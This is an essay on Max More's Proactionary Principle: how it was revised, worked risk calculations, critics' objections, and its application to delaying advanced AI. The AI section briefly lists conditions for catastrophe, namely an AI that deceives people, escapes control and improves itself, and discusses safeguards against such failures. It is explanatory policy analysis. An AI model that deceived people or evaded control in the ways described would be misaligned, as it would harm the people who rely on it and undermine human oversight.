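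The last step is to set a trigger for revisiting the decision. The review should come late enough for conditions to have changed, but early enough for people to correct a mistake at reasonable expense.

### Four versions, 2004 to 2008

More revised the text repeatedly. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is dated 29 July, and its introduction mentions nine component principles, although ten follow. On 8 November 2005, More sent an "almost-final version" to the extropy-chat list for comments and explained that the principle was now the center of a book he was halfway through writing (More, *The Proactionary Principle*, 2005). In 2008 he posted another revision, *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, on his blog.

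| | Version 1.0, May 2004 | Version 1.2, July 2005 | November 2005 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Seven | Ten | Ten | Ten |
| Estimating risk | Available science, with allowance for common biases | Explicit, published forecasts; devil's advocate; review panels | Same | Adds a demand for the best-validated methods |
| Affected parties | No provision | May contribute to the decision | Same | May also contribute through legitimate representatives |
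| Differing values | No provision | No provision | People make their own tradeoffs where feasible | The tradeoffs should be reasonable and informed |
| Proven over hypothetical threats | Separate component | Separate component, "Triage" | Part of the ranking of risks | Part of the ranking of risks |
| Humans above other species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Size of a restriction | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate and as narrow as possible |
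| Later review | No provision | Once conditions may have changed | Same | Also soon enough to correct mistakes |

In July 2005 More added three components, which were openness, simplicity and later review. A change to the opening summary matters more than any of them. In version 1.0, freedom to innovate implied duties only "when restrictive measures are proposed", so the duties fell on regulators and critics. From 2005 they also fell on people deciding whether and how to develop or deploy a technology. The same revision replaced "Protect people's freedom" with "Give a high priority to people's freedom", which allows other values to take precedence sometimes.

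In November 2005, More merged triage into the ranking of risks to make room for the new component on differing values. It favors letting people accept a risk for themselves over forbidding it to everyone. That works for a medicine with known side effects, but it helps little when the harm falls on people who never agreed to it.

In 2008, More dropped the priority of humans over other species without giving a reason. The change makes little practical difference, because he still placed even non-lethal threats to human health above threats to the environment. But the deleted line had protected "human and other intelligent life", and the 2008 list does not mention other intelligent beings.

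### A worked example

Suppose a new product would save 10,000 lives a year. There is a 2% chance that in its first year it will also have a side effect that kills 50,000 people, but doctors could avert half of those deaths by adapting their treatment. The expected loss is

0.02 × 50,000 × ½ = 500 lives.

Regulators are considering a one-year ban and a staged release, in which a small group of users receives the product first. The staged release would cause 200 deaths through delay and remove 80% of the expected loss.

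| Option | Lives lost through delay | Expected deaths from the side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| One-year ban | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Staged release | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The ban fails because it gives up 10,000 lives to save 500. It would pass only if the chance of the side effect were above 40%. The staged release passes because it saves 400 lives and loses 200, and it would pass at any chance above 1%. A regulator who followed Wingspread would probably keep the product off the market until its maker had shown it to be safe. A regulator who applied Rio's reasoning to a health risk could choose the staged release as a cost-effective measure, and would then agree with More.

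The discount for adaptation doesn't change either result, but it can decide closer cases. Suppose a stricter staged release results in 600 deaths and also removes 80% of the loss. It would save 800 lives without the discount and pass, but with the discount it saves only 400 and fails. Overestimating how well people will adapt can therefore lead to the rejection of a worthwhile restriction.

The calculation resembles a test from the common law, the tradition More accused precautionists of abandoning. In a comment on Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, a notice of version 1.0, Stephen Gordon described the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 negligence case. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss, P × L. If B is larger, accepting the risk is reasonable. For the staged release, B is 200 lives and the precaution reduces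 P × L by 400, so it is worth taking.

Up to this point an ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reach the same answers as More. Their answers can differ when the 2% figure is in dispute. Suppose experts' estimates run from 0.2% to 3.8%, with an average of 2%. The analyst would use the average and choose the staged release. Under More's rule, supporters of the staged release have to show that the risk is high enough. If they can't rule out the estimates below 1%, the product may go ahead unrestricted, with 200 additional deaths expected. How often this happens depends on how strong the proof must be, which More did not specify.

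The test for considering a restriction also differs from an analyst's method, which multiplies probability by severity so that a large enough harm can make up for a small chance. Max More required probability and severity each to be significant. If officials decide that 2% is not significant, they may not even consider the staged release, although it would save lives on balance. His preference for more certain threats also gives unlikely harms less weight, because an expected loss already includes probability and the ranking counts it again.

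Max More also valued the freedom to innovate because people learn by trying things, a benefit that is hard to measure in lives saved and lost. In the 2005 talk he described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". This fairly describes his rules for forecasting and counting costs, but the burden of proof favors innovation whenever the evidence is unclear.

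## Objections to the principle and the case of advanced AI

The Proactionary Principle favors innovation whenever the evidence is unclear, which is often, because little is known about new technologies. Critics have mostly asked whether that default is fair and what happens if it is wrong. Both questions matter most for advanced AI, where More still defends the principle.

### The burden of proof

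Holbrook and Briggle argue that More could present the two principles as opposites only by describing precaution in its most extreme form. More quoted the milder Rio text but argued as if precaution of any kind would have left humanity without electricity or X-rays. A critic could just as easily caricature More's principle as a licence to ignore all risk. In practice, no serious precautionary thinker wants to halt all industry, and no proactionary would spread an unknown chemical everywhere. Holbrook and Briggle therefore place both principles on one scale of how much people should know before they act. In the wide middle range of that scale, either principle could lead to the same policy.

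More's best reply is that officials can apply a mildly worded principle severely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Holbrook and Briggle cite, goes further and calls the precautionary principle incoherent. Strict testing protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones, so precaution can justify both more testing and less. This criticism also applies to mild versions of the principle unless they include the risks of inaction, as the European Commission's does.

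More's default in favour of innovators is harder to defend as neutral. He promised to weigh all the consequences of a decision, good and bad, but then gave innovators the benefit of the doubt. Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk", under which the parties would work out, case by case, who has to reduce the uncertainty, who bears which possible harms, and who repairs the damage. In fracking, for example, drilling companies gain by starting early, while their neighbours would rather wait until someone knows what the chemicals do to the groundwater.

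Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska, his co-author on *The Proactionary Imperative*, answered them by email. In the published version, *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013), Fuller accepts that the burden of proof is not neutral. He says it includes "presumptions about where society is supposed to be going" and thinks people should choose between these openly, as they do between political parties.

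Fuller is right that decision makers need some default when the evidence is inconclusive, but they don't need the same default for every technology. Criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil courts because a wrongful conviction does more damage than a wrong ruling about a debt. A regulator could similarly ask for more proof of safety when the worst possible outcome is more severe, whereas More put the burden of proof on the same side in every case.

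### Unproven threats and irreversible errors

More's preference for "known and proven" threats over hypothetical ones creates a similar problem, since every unprecedented disaster is hypothetical until it happens. He defended it by arguing that money and attention are limited. A reader of Econlib's post suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) to the ranking, a qualification the 2005 text lacks. With that change, a proven threat would come first only if the hypothetical one was no worse.

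In an April 2023 essay on AI, which Cannon (2023) summarises in *AI Apocalypse*, More also argued that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have consistently been wrong, so he would require strong evidence before taking such a claim seriously. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that extinction has never happened, whatever the risk was. Some hypothetical threats also turn out to be real. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, eleven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

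More's other defence of acting first is that people learn by doing so. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, developed this argument in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium. Early critics of the car worried that the engine would explode or the brakes would fail. The larger harms, such as pollution, road deaths and long commutes, appeared only when cars were common, and no laboratory test would have revealed them. Kelly concluded that people should try out a new technology immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists.

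Kelly reduced More's ten components to five: anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking of risks, rapid compensation for harm, and redirection in place of prohibition. He thinks bans only move a technology somewhere else, so he would rather find it a better use. For example, he would stop spraying DDT on crops and use it in houses against malaria. Like More, he gives priority to proven threats, but his own example shows the weakness of this approach. If a technology's worst effects appear only when it is everywhere, people discover them when it is hardest to withdraw.

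Fuller and Lipinska accept still more risk on society's behalf, whereas More prefers to let individuals accept risks for themselves. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller sums up their version of the principle as "No pain, no gain". He wants the proactionary principle to govern innovation as a whole, with precaution only as a side constraint, which is roughly the reverse of European law. He thinks in terms of compensation for losses that precautionaries see as irreversible. A reformed welfare state would reward people for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. One of his precedents is the Great Society programme of the 1960s, in which the US government experimented on the population with policies such as busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods.

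Compensation also requires survivors and somebody to pay them. Resilience's *Ruin is forever* (2014) makes this point in defence of precaution, saying that the dead "cannot mount a comeback". The essay also calls the destruction of all life infinitely worse than the destruction of a tenth of it. But every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of ruin, so a decision maker who counts ruin as an infinite loss can't choose between them. The weaker claim that trial and error works only if people survive the error is enough to limit More's argument. Fuller answers that refusing to change in a changing world is itself "a formula for species extinction". If so, decision makers have to compare two irreversible risks, and neither principle provides the figures needed to compare them.

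The futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a compromise that directly addresses irreversibility. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post that quotes and questions his proposal, gives the central rule as "a strong bias towards the ability to step back" if harm becomes more likely. Developers of genetically modified crops, for instance, would design them to be removable from the environment. Cascio kept several of More's requirements, including a scientific basis, a count of the benefits lost through delay, and later review. He admitted that reversal may be impossible and that nobody can foresee every outcome.

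The post adds that companies will not withdraw a profitable product, that black markets will evade controls, and that armies never give up a weapon. The last claim is too strong, since South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs. But all three objections are right that the people who profit from a technology may not want to reverse it, even when reversing it is technically possible.

### More's argument with Wood

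More wrote his April 2023 essay, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on global risks, called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT. He called the pause "a terrible idea". According to Cannon, he expected China and Russia to ignore it and warned of a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during a pause and makes progress more abrupt afterwards. He also objected that a pause would delay medical research. But he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, favored special-purpose AI over general AI, and wanted reasonable transparency from the industry.

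Max More doubted that a superintelligence would harm humanity, partly because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. That principle assumes that neither party can take what the other has, but people fear that a superintelligence could do just that. He also expected there to be many AIs with conflicting goals, so that no single one could rule.

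More published a second essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", in June 2023. He wanted people to give what AI could save as much attention as existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The futurist David Wood (2023) raised three objections in *The rise of AI*, and More replied in the comments.

Wood thought the essay offered only two choices, stopping AI or hurrying towards it, and left out responsible development. More rejected this reading. He had proposed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and he wanted existing liability law, including product recalls, to apply to AI companies. He was right on this point, since someone who wanted AI as fast as possible would have asked for an exemption from that law.

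The objection about probability did more damage. More had taken a list from the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives a small number even if each is substantial. At 50% each, the result is

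0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

If each condition has a 90% probability, the product is 43%, so the method is very sensitive to its inputs. It also gives the wrong result if an analyst treats the conditions as independent. For example, a deceptive and highly intelligent AI is more likely to be uncontrollable, which makes the joint probability higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

Wood himself objected that the list describes only one route to failure. Developers may misconfigure an AI or give it a flawed design, attackers may hack it, it may meet conditions its makers didn't anticipate, or several AIs may interact badly. The probabilities of separate routes add up. If multiplying the probabilities of its conditions gives each of five routes a 0.4% chance, the total is just under 2%.

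More conceded part of this. He wrote that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and had presented his list as obstacles to disaster without multiplying their probabilities. He agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks but still thought his approach mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom. That defence doesn't fully work, because several of Wood's routes could also end in extinction. Krishnan's condition that the AI be unique is also unnecessary if a group of AIs could cause the disaster.

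Wood's remaining objection was about regulation. He would let people make mistakes and learn from them when failures are local and cause only "harm", but he wanted a different approach where a failure could mean global "ruin". More answered that a central department of AI would follow its own incentives and probably fall under the influence of the industry it regulated. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation. He preferred liability, contract law and insurance. These give companies a reason to prevent accidents that a court can deal with afterwards, and some of that care should also make larger accidents less likely. But they give companies no extra reason to prevent an accident so large that no court would survive it, and no insurer could pay for such an accident.

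### The 2025 essays and the 2026 debate

More later gave greater weight to doubts about the speed of progress. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (22 June 2025), he argued that old business systems, slow organisations, differing regulations and distrust would turn an explosion of progress into a surge, and that human-level AI would not automatically lead to superintelligence. A reader commenting on his essay "The Non-Singular Singularity" (24 August 2025) noted that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% in the next 35 years. A commenter who appears to be More replied, agreeing that there was no trend towards faster growth and "no sign" yet of one from AI.

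He has also told Turing Church that he doubts current language models will solve ageing in the immediate future. These doubts weaken his case against delaying AI, because fewer people would die as a result of a delay if AI will not soon end ageing.

In January 2026, More nevertheless made ageing central to an online debate with Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. According to Mindplex, whose writer openly takes the pro-AI side, he stressed that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a fuller summary of the debate, also reports his arguments that only an authoritarian world regime could really stop AI and that AIs with different training would have no obvious reason to turn against humans in the same way.

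Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people just as badly as an AI with a single goal. More's diversity of AIs would protect people only if some of them were both friendly and strong enough to restrain the rest.

Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky. He favored a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes, although he admitted that it would eventually fail. He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without such control. More's liability rules suit a danger like viruses. Yudkowsky saw AI as closer to nuclear weapons and proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centers in countries that defied it.

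Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences of machines, as they would in any lasting relationship. In 1998 Yudkowsky had trusted humans even less than AIs, but he now put what hope he had in making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way.

### Would a one-year delay pass?

Suppose that a superintelligence is ready to launch, and that it has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and would otherwise end ageing at once. The expected loss is 80 million lives. A one-year delay for safety work would halve the risk and so save 40 million. Ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, so the delay would cost

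100,000 × 365 = 36.5 million lives.

The delay passes by 3.5 million lives, a small margin that a change in any one input can reverse.

| Change to the example | Saved by delay (millions) | Lost through delay (millions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 36.5 | Delay |
| The initial extinction risk is 0.5% | 20 | 36.5 | Launch |
| Safety work removes only a tenth of the risk | 8 | 36.5 | Launch |
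| AI has only a 50% chance of ending ageing | 40 | 18.3 | Delay |
| AI would prevent all 170,000 daily deaths from any cause | 40 | 62 | Launch |
| AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other sources | 40 | 44.5 | Launch |

More's principle also requires decision makers to consider alternatives. If the special-purpose AI he favored in 2023 could prevent half of the deaths from ageing during the delay, the death toll from waiting would again fall to 18.3 million.

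Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made a more elaborate calculation for people who are alive now. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

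(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is worth taking today, because waiting may make the launch safer. When Bostrom included that possibility, the best delay was usually a few years at most. It grew longer if the initial risk was very high and safety work was slow. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, called the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does favor reaching the capability quickly, but for many of his assumptions he also recommends a brief pause before full deployment.

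Counting future generations changes the answer far more than any row of the table. Suppose 800 billion people will live later if humanity survives. The one-year delay then saves about 4 billion expected lives, a hundred times as many as before, while the harm it does barely changes. Reducing the risk by 0.005 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had set this view aside and that it would matter to an overall judgment.

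More's ranking of risks gives no single answer on whether to launch advanced AI. Three of his criteria favor launching because ageing is immediate, proven and certain, but another favors delay because extinction is irreversible. Each death from ageing is irreversible too, but humanity survives it. More's November 2005 draft puts immediate threats before distant ones, then proven before hypothetical ones, and puts irreversible before transient ones only in the last item. Someone who applied the list in strict order would decide to launch without ever considering irreversibility. If the criteria applied only "other things being equal", as the Econlib reader has it, none of them would settle the question, and the decision would again depend on the expected deaths.

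The burden of proof also favors launching. For people alive now, the delay has to reduce the extinction risk by at least 0.46 percentage points, because 36.5 million is 0.46% of 8 billion. Supporters of the delay can't prove that it will if experts' estimates of the initial risk range from 0.1% to 10%. Officials might not even weigh the delay's benefits if they decide that a 1% chance of extinction is not "significant".

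In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, proposed a much longer delay, with governments postponing superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that determine how the models behave. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end ageing at once, the ten-year delay would result in 365 million additional deaths. To be worthwhile for people alive now, it would have to reduce the extinction risk by about 4.6 percentage points, or by about 0.05 points if the 800 billion future people are counted. Under More's rule, the project would have to prove a reduction of that size.
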